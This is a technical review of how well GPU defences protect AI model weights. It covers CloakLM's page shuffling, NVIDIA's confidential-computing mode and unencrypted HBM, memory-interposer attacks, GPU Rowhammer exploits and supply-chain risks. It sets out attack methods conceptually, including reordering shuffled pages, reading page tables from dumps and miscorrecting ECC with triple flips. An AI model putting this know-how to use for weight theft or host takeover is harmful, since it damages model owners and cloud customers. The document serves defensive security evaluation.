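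The second attack achieved less than the CloakLM paper suggests. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied a feature that divides one NVIDIA GPU among several customers. They found that the customers still shared a cache for address translations, and used it to pass data secretly from one partition to another. The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a 14 GB model would take about six weeks. The attack also required a malicious program already running in the victim's partition.

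Jain and colleagues say that Zhang and colleagues copied GPU memory at high speed over an idle bus, using a machine that takes no part in serving the model. But Zhang and colleagues did the fast copying with a research tool that relied on a modified driver on the GPU's own host. That driver is trusted in CloakLM's threat model. A fast memory dump is still a useful test, because an attacker might obtain one another way.

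#### What the tests found

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. They describe the memory as HBM, but the L40S uses GDDR6 chips on the circuit board. The table shows what share of the virtual address ranges lay in contiguous physical pages, and how long one shuffle took:

| Model | GPUs | Contiguous by default | Contiguous with CloakLM | Time per shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 s |
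| Qwen 3 14B | 1 | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 s |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2 | – | – | 2.81 s |
| Qwen 3 30B (mixture of experts) | 2 | – | – | 2.95 s |

Between shuffles, the models generated tokens as fast as before. This is plausible because a GPU streams through gigabytes of weights for each token, so a jump every 2 MB makes little difference. The extra bus traffic slowed loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8B model and 35.5 seconds for the 30B model. It also made copying 48 GB out of the GPU take over 8 minutes instead of about 45 seconds.

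For the dump attack, the researchers gave the attacker the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. The attacker grouped contiguous pages into segments and tried different orders until the model produced the known output. Against ordinary vLLM, the attack rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it failed to rebuild even a 64 MB model in the same time.

The evidence on Hermes is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no bus-snooping hardware, so they recorded transfers in software and generated the packets that a snooping device would have captured. Their target was a small image classifier with two classes. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance level if the classes are balanced. But they did not adapt the attack to expect shuffled layers. An adapted attack could recover much of the order from the layers'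 shapes, because layers in a small classifier often differ in shape and each layer's output must fit the next layer's input. Shape would help less with a language model, whose layers are mostly identical in size.

### Could an attacker put the pages back in order?

Jain and colleagues say their goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". By their standard, CloakLM would succeed if rebuilding the model took more effort than training an equivalent one. An attack that fails after eight hours does not show that CloakLM meets this standard, especially since the attack only tried different page orders without using the pages' contents. CloakLM leaves the weights readable, as does NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode inside the GPU's memory.

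A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which have 32! (about 3 × 10³⁵) possible orders, too many for any computer to try. But an attacker faces that many only if they have to guess the whole order at once. If they could tell from the contents whether one page follows another, they would need to check at most 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs.

Random page order would offer almost no protection if the private model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, because an attacker could match most pages to the public pages they closely resemble. At two bytes per weight, each page holds about a million weights, so an 8B model has about 8,000 pages. Comparing every private page with every public one takes 64 million comparisons, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

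A model trained from scratch has no public counterpart, but its pages may still contain clues. Most weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have rows of 4,096 weights, so a page holds 256 complete rows. Each column multiplies the same input feature in every row, and some features may get larger weights than others throughout a matrix. Pages from the same matrix could then be recognisable by their pattern of large and small columns. Working out the order of pages within a matrix would probably be harder, but the attacker could check small groups of pages separately. The attacker also would not need to recover every order exactly, because a feed-forward layer computes the same result if its hidden units are reordered, provided the matrices before and after them are reordered to match.

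Jain and colleagues did not test any such method. The closest evidence is ArrowMatch and the attack on ShadowNet, both described in the previous section. They undid defences that changed the weights as well as their order, whereas CloakLM changes only the order. Both attacks relied on public models, so they provide little evidence about models trained from scratch.

An attacker with a full dump might not need statistics. CloakLM assumes that the attacker cannot read the page tables, which record where every virtual page lies. But when Zhang and colleagues dumped the memory of GPUs from the two generations before the L40S for their TunneLs study, they found the page tables of every running program. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* also describes page tables in a GPU's GDDR6 memory. If the L40S stores them the same way, a full dump contains what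 the attacker needs to undo the page shuffle. Each layer would then be in one piece, though the layers would still be in random order.

Moving the pages while the model runs makes a slow dump less reliable. If generating a token takes 50 milliseconds, shuffling every 1,000 tokens means a shuffle every 50 seconds, or about ten during an 8-minute dump. If each shuffle moved every page to a random place, the dump would miss about a third of the pages and capture others twice. But the weights never change, so the attacker could discard the duplicates and run the dump again. Ten dumps would probably capture every page and take less than an hour and a half. The shuffling would use about 3% of the GPU's time.

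## Trusting the memory inside the GPU package

CloakLM assumes that an attacker can copy a GPU's memory and tries to make the copy useless. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also leaves the weights readable in memory, but it is designed to stop the attacker from copying them. The GPU rejects outside requests for the protected part of its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the host. Data moving between the compute die and the HBM inside the package is unencrypted.

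Some customers use the mode to hide their data from the cloud company whose GPUs they rent. Others have trained a model and want to run it on someone else's machines without revealing the weights. These machines may be on a client's own premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. In either case, the opponent may control the host's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides a computer into virtual machines. A client who owns the GPU can also take as long as they like to attack it physically.

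*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's security goals. The host must not be able to read or alter the customer's code and data. An attacker must also not be able to extract anything from buses such as PCIe and DDR memory with an interposer, a board inserted into a connection to observe or change its signals. The white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

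### The case for leaving HBM unencrypted

A physical attacker needs somewhere to attach a tool. Engineers routinely put bus analysers between a host and a PCIe device to record the traffic, and the Hermes attack used one to steal models. Server memory modules plug into sockets, where the DDRop board fits. HBM has no socket, and its wires never reach the circuit board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, explains that an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense wiring under protective layers, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA considers HBM secure against common physical tools such as interposers.

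Encrypting the PCIe link also takes less work than encrypting the HBM, because less data crosses the link. A 14 GB model crosses it once, when the model loads. When the GPU then generates text for a single user, it reads nearly all the weights from HBM for every token, so 1,000 tokens require about 14 TB of reads. If the HBM were encrypted, the GPU would have to decrypt all of that data, about a thousand times as much as crossed the link, and the difference would grow with each additional token.

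Access control also suits GPUs because they run whatever their users have compiled, whereas MgX relies on a fixed schedule. Encrypting HBM with freshness for all such programs would require stored version numbers and an integrity tree, as in SGX. A GPU that only controls access needs neither, because it just checks where a request comes from and where the data is going.

Because the HBM is trusted, it and the arithmetic units run at full speed, and most programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run unchanged. The remaining overhead comes mainly from exchanges with the host. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential computing mode lowers throughput by 1.0 to 7.5% for one large language model on Blackwell GPUs.

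### Following one set of weights

Suppose a company wants to run its 14 GB model on a rented H100. It uploads the weights in an encrypted file and keeps the key. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the hypervisor and everyone else on the host. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires a CPU that can do this. Intel calls the feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP.

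Before any weights move, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others are listening, to agree on a shared secret with the GPU System Processor, which sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Both sides then derive their session keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, of which 32 belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU.

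The GPU also provides an attestation report, a signed record of its firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the company can release the file's key to the virtual machine. The weights then pass through six places:

| Location of the weights | Encrypted | Access-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| File in cloud storage | Yes, with the company's key | Not needed for secrecy |
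| Private memory of the virtual machine | Yes, by the CPU | Yes, by the CPU |
| Bounce buffer in the host's shared memory | Yes, with a session key | No |
| PCIe link | Yes, with the same session key | No |
| Protected region of the HBM | No | Yes, by the GPU |
| Caches and arithmetic units on the compute die | No | Yes, by the GPU |

The virtual machine reads the file and decrypts it in its private memory. Programs inside the virtual machine can read the weights, but the CPU encrypts them again on the way to DRAM, with a key unique to this virtual machine. The CPU also blocks the hypervisor from reading these pages, even as ciphertext. DDRop matters at this stage, while the weights are still in the server's memory modules.

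The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights with AES-GCM under a 256-bit session key and copies them into a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the GPU and everyone on the host can read. AES-GCM combines counter-mode encryption with an authentication tag. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the weights and writes them to the protected region of the HBM. On early H100 systems the CPU could encrypt only about 4 GB per second, so a 14 GB model would take about 3.5 seconds to transfer.

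The link also detects replayed messages. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, both ends keep a 96-bit counter and increment it after each message, and the receiver decrypts with its own counter, ignoring any value that arrives with the message. If an attacker records message 7 and sends it again in place of message 8, the GPU uses counter 8 and the authentication tag check fails.

One counter at each end of a link is enough for replay protection because the link delivers every message once and in order. Memory needs more counters because programs read and write it in any order, so NVIDIA can protect a link against replay with far less storage than SGX needed for memory.

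The weights travel unencrypted from the HBM to the caches and arithmetic units. Results take the reverse route, and a copy engine encrypts them before they reach the bounce buffer. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

Newer hardware can remove the bounce buffer by using two PCIe standards. TDISP lets a virtual machine admit a device into its trusted environment, and IDE encrypts the link in hardware, so the GPU can read the virtual machine's memory directly. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support the standards. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this as a future option for the B100 and B200.

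### How the GPU guards its memory

NVIDIA calls the guarded part of the HBM the compute protected region. One firewall blocks the host from reaching it over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The rest of the GPU's memory stays accessible from outside because the GPU needs somewhere to exchange encrypted data.

The GPU also has to stop its own circuits from moving data out of the protected region. Once a compute engine has accessed that region, the hardware blocks it from all memory outside, and any attempt to reach that memory causes a fault. User programs can move data across the boundary only through the copy engines, which encrypt it on the way out. A faulty or malicious program running on the GPU therefore cannot simply write readable weights into the open part of memory.

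Maintenance interfaces provide other routes into a GPU. A server's management controller lets technicians control the machine remotely, and chips have a debugging port called JTAG. In confidential mode, the GPU disables JTAG and limits the management controller to basic information about the card's health. It also turns off its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing.

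The host can normally also access the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested how many of these the mode hides by reading the whole 16 MB register space of an H100 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether those still readable are harmless.

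Gu and colleagues also examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of commands sent to the processor that manages the GPU, but leaves most of the metadata readable, so a hostile host can follow the commands' progress. The host may also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the positions in the queue. The time that large transfers take can reveal their size. The researchers reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. None of them exposes the weights, but the researchers could not assess CUDA's own transfers because CUDA is closed source.

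All these guards work on requests that pass through the GPU's own logic, so they cannot stop a probe inside the package, or a malicious circuit in a memory die, from reading the HBM directly.

### From protected films to linked GPUs

NVIDIA's approach grew out of copy protection for films. Its GPUs already had a video protected region, a part of memory that held decoded frames in readable form. A secured display engine could send the frames to a screen, but any other engine that read them would fault if it tried to write outside the region.

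NVIDIA's engineers first adapted this idea to Ampere, the generation before the H100's. Their prototype, which Microsoft offered to selected Azure cloud customers, kept data secret but not code, and could not guarantee the integrity of either. The team then asked for the missing hardware late in the H100's development. Early access to the finished mode began in July 2023, and *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024) dates general availability to the last week of April 2024.

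Academic researchers had proposed protected GPUs earlier. Gu and colleagues describe Graviton (2018), which changed the GPU's command processor, and HIX (2019), which changed the connection between CPU and GPU. Graviton's inventors could not modify an NVIDIA chip, so they tested their design by emulation. HIX did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Gu and colleagues call the H100's mode the first commercial one for GPUs.

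In its basic form, the H100's confidential computing mode assigns one GPU to one virtual machine. Large models need several GPUs, so NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, which gives a virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switch chips that connect them. It encrypts PCIe traffic but not the NVLink traffic between the GPUs. The argument from packaging does not apply to NVLink, which runs between packages, so the customer has to trust the wiring and switches. When a language model is split across the GPUs, these links carry activations computed from users' prompts, and in some forms of training they also carry weights.

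Blackwell, the next generation, closes this gap. According to replies in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, its NVLink has dedicated encryption hardware that works at close to full speed. The feature became available after the chips did, and in its August 2025 release notes NVIDIA (2025) still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine. A user in the forum thread later reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with a newer driver, and NVIDIA now lists up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

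In the August 2025 release, neither Protected PCIe nor the Blackwell mode could replace its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warned Protected PCIe users that a sophisticated attacker could record the ciphertext and try to break it or the key. These users had to shut down the virtual machine and start another to get new keys.

| Platform | GPUs protected together | PCIe | NVLink | GPU memory |
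|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, basic mode | 1 | Encrypted | Blocked | HBM, unencrypted |
| H100, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted | HBM, unencrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, no encryption mentioned |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM4, no encryption mentioned |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | – | DRAM outside the package, encrypted |

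Intel and AMD provide the system's confidential virtual machine, and cloud providers rent it out together with the GPU. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*, for example, lists a single H100 and Intel's TDX as requirements. Google designs its own accelerators, but in this service NVIDIA provides the accelerator's protection.

Gu and colleagues point to work on IPUs, a type of AI processor, and on neural processing units, whose hardware researchers could change more easily than an NVIDIA GPU's. One such design, TNPU, encrypts and checks its DRAM.

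### Does "every bus" include the HBM?

The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it "encrypts every bus", and StorageReview describes every bus as "encrypted in transit". Taken literally, these descriptions would include the connection between each GPU and its HBM4, the newest type of HBM, which would mean that NVIDIA had abandoned its position that memory inside the package needs no encryption.

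NVIDIA's own technical description of the platform is narrower. NVIDIA lists encryption for links that connect a chip to something outside its package, namely NVLink between GPUs, NVLink-C2C between CPUs and GPUs, and PCIe, together with the TDISP standard. It does not list the HBM4 interface. On its product page, NVIDIA claims security "across the full rack-scale platform" but does not mention HBM4 encryption either. HBM4 probably remains unencrypted, as HBM was on the H100, though neither document confirms this or rules it out.

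Bandwidth would be a strong reason to leave the HBM4 unencrypted. Each Rubin GPU can read and write its HBM4 at up to 22 TB per second, while NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe together carry about 5.7 TB per second, counting both directions. Encrypting the HBM4 as well would require nearly four times the encryption capacity needed for all the links combined.

The packaging argument does not cover the rack's CPU memory, which is LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM, on modules that technicians can replace. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the rack holds 54 TB of LPDDR5X and 20.7 TB of HBM4, so almost three quarters of this memory is outside the GPU packages.

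Programs can treat both kinds of memory as a single pool. NVIDIA suggests using the LPDDR5X for KV caches, which hold the keys and values of earlier tokens that a language model rereads for each new token. A KV cache contains information about the user's conversation, and someone could try to put an interposer under a removable module. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the memory of a confidential virtual machine for this reason. NVIDIA says its Vera CPU, unlike its predecessor Grace, supports confidential computing, but the company's list of protections leaves out the LPDDR5X interface too.

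### The GPU whose memory lies outside

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition belongs to the same generation as the B200 and has the same single-GPU confidential mode, but its memory consists of graphics DRAM chips on the circuit board. In the August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA states that transactions between this card's GPU and its external DRAM "are encrypted", but makes no such statement there about the H100 or B200.

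This difference suggests that NVIDIA chooses how to protect GPU memory based on whether a probe can reach the wires between the compute die and the DRAM. It encrypts the data on exposed wires and relies on access control when the wires stay inside the package.

A GPU needs code and data in plaintext in the caches and registers on its compute die, but not in DRAM. The RTX PRO 6000 shows that a commercial GPU can run ordinary CUDA programs with encrypted DRAM, as MgX and SGX did for other kinds of chip. This weakens one argument for leaving HBM unencrypted, which is that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them, as Gu and colleagues write. The case for unencrypted HBM therefore depends on how hard it is to reach and how much overhead encryption adds.

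NVIDIA does not mention integrity or freshness for the card's memory in these notes. Nertney and Mandakolathur include replay among the attacks the confidential mode should withstand, but they explain the defence only for messages on a link. Their goal for interposers is only to prevent leaks, and their goal of preventing changes refers to the host. An engine that encrypted the DRAM without checking its contents would meet both goals as worded.

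The missing detail matters because of Rowhammer, which researchers have already used to flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of other NVIDIA workstation GPUs. If the RTX PRO 6000 uses counter-mode encryption without tags, flipping a bit in DRAM flips the corresponding bit of the decrypted weight. If it passes the data itself through AES, a single flip scrambles a whole 16-byte block, or eight two-byte weights. The attacker then has less control over the result but does more damage with each flip. In both cases, the GPU would keep computing with the wrong weights unless another check, such as error correction, caught the change.

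Full replay protection would be surprising because CPU makers gave it up when they extended encryption to all of memory. If NVIDIA also left out the tags, an attacker probing the RTX PRO 6000's memory bus could still tamper with the weights but not read them. On an H100, an attacker who got a probe onto the HBM wires could read the weights and tamper with them.

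## Whether memory inside the package is out of reach

NVIDIA justifies leaving HBM unencrypted by assuming that attackers cannot reach it. An outsider with access to the machine could try attaching hardware to the memory's wires. A program running on the GPU could try to disturb memory cells without extra hardware, and a company that makes or mounts the memory could try to build an attack into it. The package is a serious obstacle to the outsider, but it does not keep out the program, which runs inside it, or the supplier, which helps make it.

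### What interposers have done to server memory

The best evidence on low-cost physical attacks comes from plug-in server memory. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published several attacks that use a small board between a memory module and its socket. These three show the range of methods:

| Attack | Memory | Hardware cost | What the board does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
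| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects accesses to other addresses | Corrupted or replayed memory under Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Stole secret keys from Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | Read and changed protected memory under Intel TDX, and made SEV-SNP machines use stale data |

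All three attackers also control the server's operating system or hypervisor, as a dishonest cloud provider would. They need physical access to attach their hardware, but only briefly. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop requires one brief visit to install a board, and the rest of the attack runs from software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could plant the board, someone could swap a module during delivery, or a government could compel access.

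None of these attacks breaks AES. Battering RAM and DDRop exploit the lack of a freshness check, without which old or misplaced data still decrypts. Battering RAM's inventors explain on their website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that its board behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses when the attacker flips a switch. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), this defeated firmware defences that vendors had added after BadRAM, an earlier attack by Battering RAM's inventors.

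The TEE.fail attack, which extends an earlier attack on DDR4 called WireTap, only observes memory traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore record the ciphertexts of a few known values and recognise them later. This works well on a signing routine that repeatedly looks up values in a small table, because the order of the lookups reveals the key. It works badly on weights because eight two-byte weights fill a 16-byte AES block, and together they have far too many possible values for a useful dictionary of ciphertexts.

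DDRop threatens a model more directly. When TDX's firmware creates a page table for a virtual machine, it first writes empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain and let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address. The researchers used this access to corrupt the encrypted settings of a victim's virtual machine. The corrupted settings decrypted to noise, which had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. In debug mode, the host could copy the victim's memory in plaintext. If the victim were loading a model onto a GPU, that copy could include the weights, so the attacker would not need to touch the HBM.

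This last result holds only in TDX's default mode. TDX's stronger option, cryptographic integrity, stops one virtual machine from tampering with another's memory, but an attacker could still forge their own machine's attestation.

The attacks also show that NVIDIA and the CPU makers disagree about who is responsible for stopping interposers. NVIDIA's white paper says that an interposer on DDR memory should not be able to extract anything, and NVIDIA relies on the CPU to ensure this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's goal could expect protection that the CPU makers do not promise.

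### Why the boards do not fit HBM

HBM has no socket for such a board, because the manufacturer permanently bonds each stack into the GPU's package. The stack's wires run through a thin layer of silicon under the stack and the compute die. Engineers also call this layer an interposer, but it is part of the product and unrelated to the attackers' boards.

Memory inside the package also has many more connections than a memory module, and they are much finer. A DDR5 module exchanges data over 64 wires, not counting those for error correction, through contacts a little under a millimetre apart. An HBM3 stack uses 1,024 data wires, with bumps tens of micrometres apart, and an H100 has five active stacks. HBM4 doubles the wires per stack.

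A probe on a few of these wires would capture only part of the model. Chuang and colleagues could observe just one memory channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. An H100 with five HBM3 stacks has 80 channels. If it spreads a 14 GB model evenly across them, each channel carries 175 MB. In confidential mode the host doesn't control where the GPU places its data, so an attacker could not easily get the weights they wanted onto the probed channel.

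Speed is another obstacle. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), passive DDR5 attacks required slowing the memory bus so that second-hand lab equipment could keep up. An attacker who controls a server's BIOS can slow the bus, but on a GPU the memory speed depends on the GPU's own firmware. The HBM wires are also so short that even a small probe might disturb their signals.

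Because HBM is unencrypted, the attacker would need neither a dictionary of ciphertexts nor a forged page table, which would make this part of the attack easier than on a server.

### Difficult, but perhaps not impossible

Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probing could recover weights from HBM even on a GPU in confidential mode. They do not demonstrate it, and the physical attack they cite, Hermes, recorded PCIe traffic outside the package. Gu and colleagues consider HBM much harder to attack because the wiring is dense and an attacker could destroy the chip, but they did not test this by attempting an attack.

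Estimates of this kind have become outdated for server memory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier research had put the cost of equipment for tapping the memory bus at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000, with tweezers, simple soldering irons and old logic analysers. DDR5's redesigned command bus then blocked the address trick behind Battering RAM, but within a year DDRop showed another way to interfere. The price fell because researchers found cheaper tools and better ideas, and neither is impossible for HBM. But researchers attacking server memory could start from a standard socket and buy used equipment, so the fall in price doesn't tell us much about how fast the cost of attacking HBM would drop.

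The risk of destroying the chip might also not deter a well-funded attacker, who needs only one opened GPU that still runs and passes attestation. If a GPU costs $30,000 and nine attempts in ten ruin it, the attacker would need ten GPUs on average, or $300,000, plus the cost of the laboratory. A hobbyist could not afford that, but it could be worthwhile for someone stealing a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The attacker could also do all the risky work before requesting the model, so failed attempts would not alert its owner.

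An attacker may not need to open the package. HBM stacks have test ports, which manufacturers use to check the memory after assembly. If a finished GPU connects any of these ports to its outer contacts and leaves them enabled, an attacker might reach the memory without touching the fine wires. NVIDIA disables the GPU's JTAG port in confidential mode, but a complete security case would also have to cover the memory's own test circuits.

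### Flipping bits from inside the GPU

An attacker can carry out Rowhammer by running an ordinary program on the GPU, without entering the building. The program's memory accesses come from the compute die, so placing the memory inside the package does not prevent the attack.

The first attack on GPU memory, *GPUHammer* (2025), produced eight bit flips across four banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report on the project's website that a single flip reduced a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common two-byte format for storing fractions, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then swamps everything else in the layer.

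Later attacks, including GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, targeted the GPU's page tables. A program that controls the page tables can read another user's weights as well as damage them. Memory encryption alone does not reliably prevent this. In counter mode, a bit flipped in the ciphertext is still flipped after decryption, and the GPU then decrypts whatever the program reads.

These attacks can also spread to the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how GDDRHammer and GeForge gained control of the host's memory when the IOMMU, a circuit that limits what devices can access, was off. GPUBreach succeeded even with the IOMMU on.

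All of them produced few flips, because DRAM has a built-in defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. The attackers distracted it with decoy rows, but they accessed the decoys about as often as the rows that did the damage. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. This let them concentrate on the damaging rows and access them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had. These are the results on the A6000 with error correction off:

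| Attack | Flips per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

An A5000 was more vulnerable, with about 377,000 bit flips per GB. On the A6000, an ordinary program could take control of the host in about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

### Error correction is not a MAC

NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence against Rowhammer. The workstation cards use a code that corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Lin and colleagues infer that it stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, though NVIDIA has not published the design.

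A toy code that stores the bit 0 as 0000 and the bit 1 as 1111 shows how this kind of protection fails. If one bit of a stored 0000 flips and the memory returns 0001, the decoder corrects it to the nearest valid pattern, 0000. If two bits flip and the memory returns 0011, both patterns are equally near, so the decoder reports an error it cannot correct. If three bits flip and the memory returns 0111, the nearest pattern is 1111, so the decoder changes the remaining 0 to 1 and reports a successful repair.

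GPUThor flipped three bits within one protected block on the A6000 with error correction on, and the hardware miscorrected the error by flipping a fourth. The fourth bit's position depended only on the positions of the other three, so an attacker who knows those positions can predict the result.

An error-correcting code is designed for rare, accidental errors that flip only a few bits at once. A MAC uses a secret key to detect changes, however many bits have changed and whoever changed them. It cannot repair errors, so memory that must survive ordinary faults as well as attacks also needs an error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues list integrity protection for DRAM among the defences that would stop their exploits. An attacker could still crash the GPU by flipping bits to make the checks fail.

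In four banks of the A6000, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one silent miscorrection. They tested four cards but could enable error correction only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not allow it. For those three, they counted how many flips fell close enough together to defeat the code. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) nonetheless describes the takeover as working with error correction enabled on all four cards.

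Detecting an error did not always stop the attack. After an uncorrectable error, programs on the GPU keep running for up to 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. With the IOMMU off, Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to take over the host. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this attack. Accelerators with one tag per layer carry the same risk when they check integrity late.

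The silent miscorrection was more useful to the attacker because the program did not crash and the takeover worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bit flips took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA still advises owners to keep error correction and the IOMMU on and to monitor for unusual errors. This is sensible because error correction makes the attack much slower, but error correction is no longer a security boundary.

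### Does Rowhammer work on HBM?

HBM cells can flip too. The clearest evidence is *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), a laboratory study of six HBM2 chips. The researchers characterised the weakness in these chips, worked out how one chip's undisclosed defence operated, and found a practical access pattern that got past it.

Attacks through a GPU have so far failed. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100 with HBM2e. Lin and colleagues tried the stronger GPUThor patterns on an A30 with HBM2, using rows from 1 GB of its memory, and also saw none. They suggest that the memory may have a different built-in defence that needs a more sophisticated attack, or that it may not be vulnerable.

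The results on GDDR6 are a reason not to read too much into these failures. GPUThor's patterns produced 18,756 flips on an RTX A4500, where GPUHammer's had produced 19, so a low count may reflect the patterns used rather than a robust card. A pattern tuned to the defence in one type of memory is a poor test of another type. Several newer GDDR6 cards also showed no flips.

The Next Web relays a press report that the takeover can still work on the A100. In the paper, Lin and colleagues claim only that the A100 can contain a detected error without resetting the whole GPU, but still uses a code that a triple flip could get past. They do not show that anyone can cause a triple flip in its HBM. They leave HBM3, which has additional error correction on the memory dies, to future work. That extra correction makes flips harder for both attackers and defenders to see.

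Confidential mode reduces the opportunity for these attacks by giving the whole GPU to one virtual machine, so a stranger cannot rent time on it. But the customer may run untrusted code inside that virtual machine, such as a downloaded package or a program written by an AI agent, and that code could attack the weights if HBM3 turns out to be vulnerable.

### The companies that build the package

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, which contains the circuits that connect the DRAM to the processor. TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's compute dies and mounts HBM stacks beside them, and packaging contractors do some of the assembly. An H100 therefore already contains parts from at least two companies when it reaches a server maker or cloud provider.

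The base die is the obvious place for a malicious circuit, because all the stack's traffic passes through it and it already contains logic. Memory makers used to produce base dies themselves, but for HBM4, SK hynix has turned to TSMC, whose processes allow more complex logic, while Samsung uses its own foundry. More complex base dies can do more, but they leave more circuitry for an inspector to check.

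If TSMC makes both the base die and the compute die, encrypting the HBM would not protect the weights from TSMC, because the compute die holds the keys. Encryption could still protect them from the company that designed the base die, or from someone who altered the DRAM above it. It moves trust from the memory supplier to the maker of the compute die, whom the customer has to trust anyway.

The package gives no protection against a memory stack that was already malicious when the factory mounted it. If anything, the package helps hide a malicious stack, because a customer cannot remove and examine it without destroying the GPU. Attestation does not reveal it either, because the H100's report covers firmware and configuration, which an extra circuit in a memory die need not change. Memory with a dormant implant would also pass ordinary factory tests, which check that it stores and returns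 data correctly.

There is good reason to trust these suppliers, since they have few large customers and getting caught tampering would be ruinous. But an employee could act without the company's knowledge, or a government could force it to tamper. For now, the concern is that suppliers have the opportunity, as no malicious implant has been demonstrated. In all the attacks described above, the researchers worked with genuine memory and either added their own hardware or exploited weak cells.

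### Evidence that would settle it

For physical attacks, the most useful evidence would be a serious attempt to read HBM on a working GPU. A successful attempt would show that the package does not keep all attackers out, and its cost and failure rate would show which attackers to worry about. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, but still useful if an independent laboratory published its budget, its methods and the number of GPUs it destroyed. NVIDIA could also state whether the HBM's test ports are reachable from outside the package, which engineers could determine without an attack.

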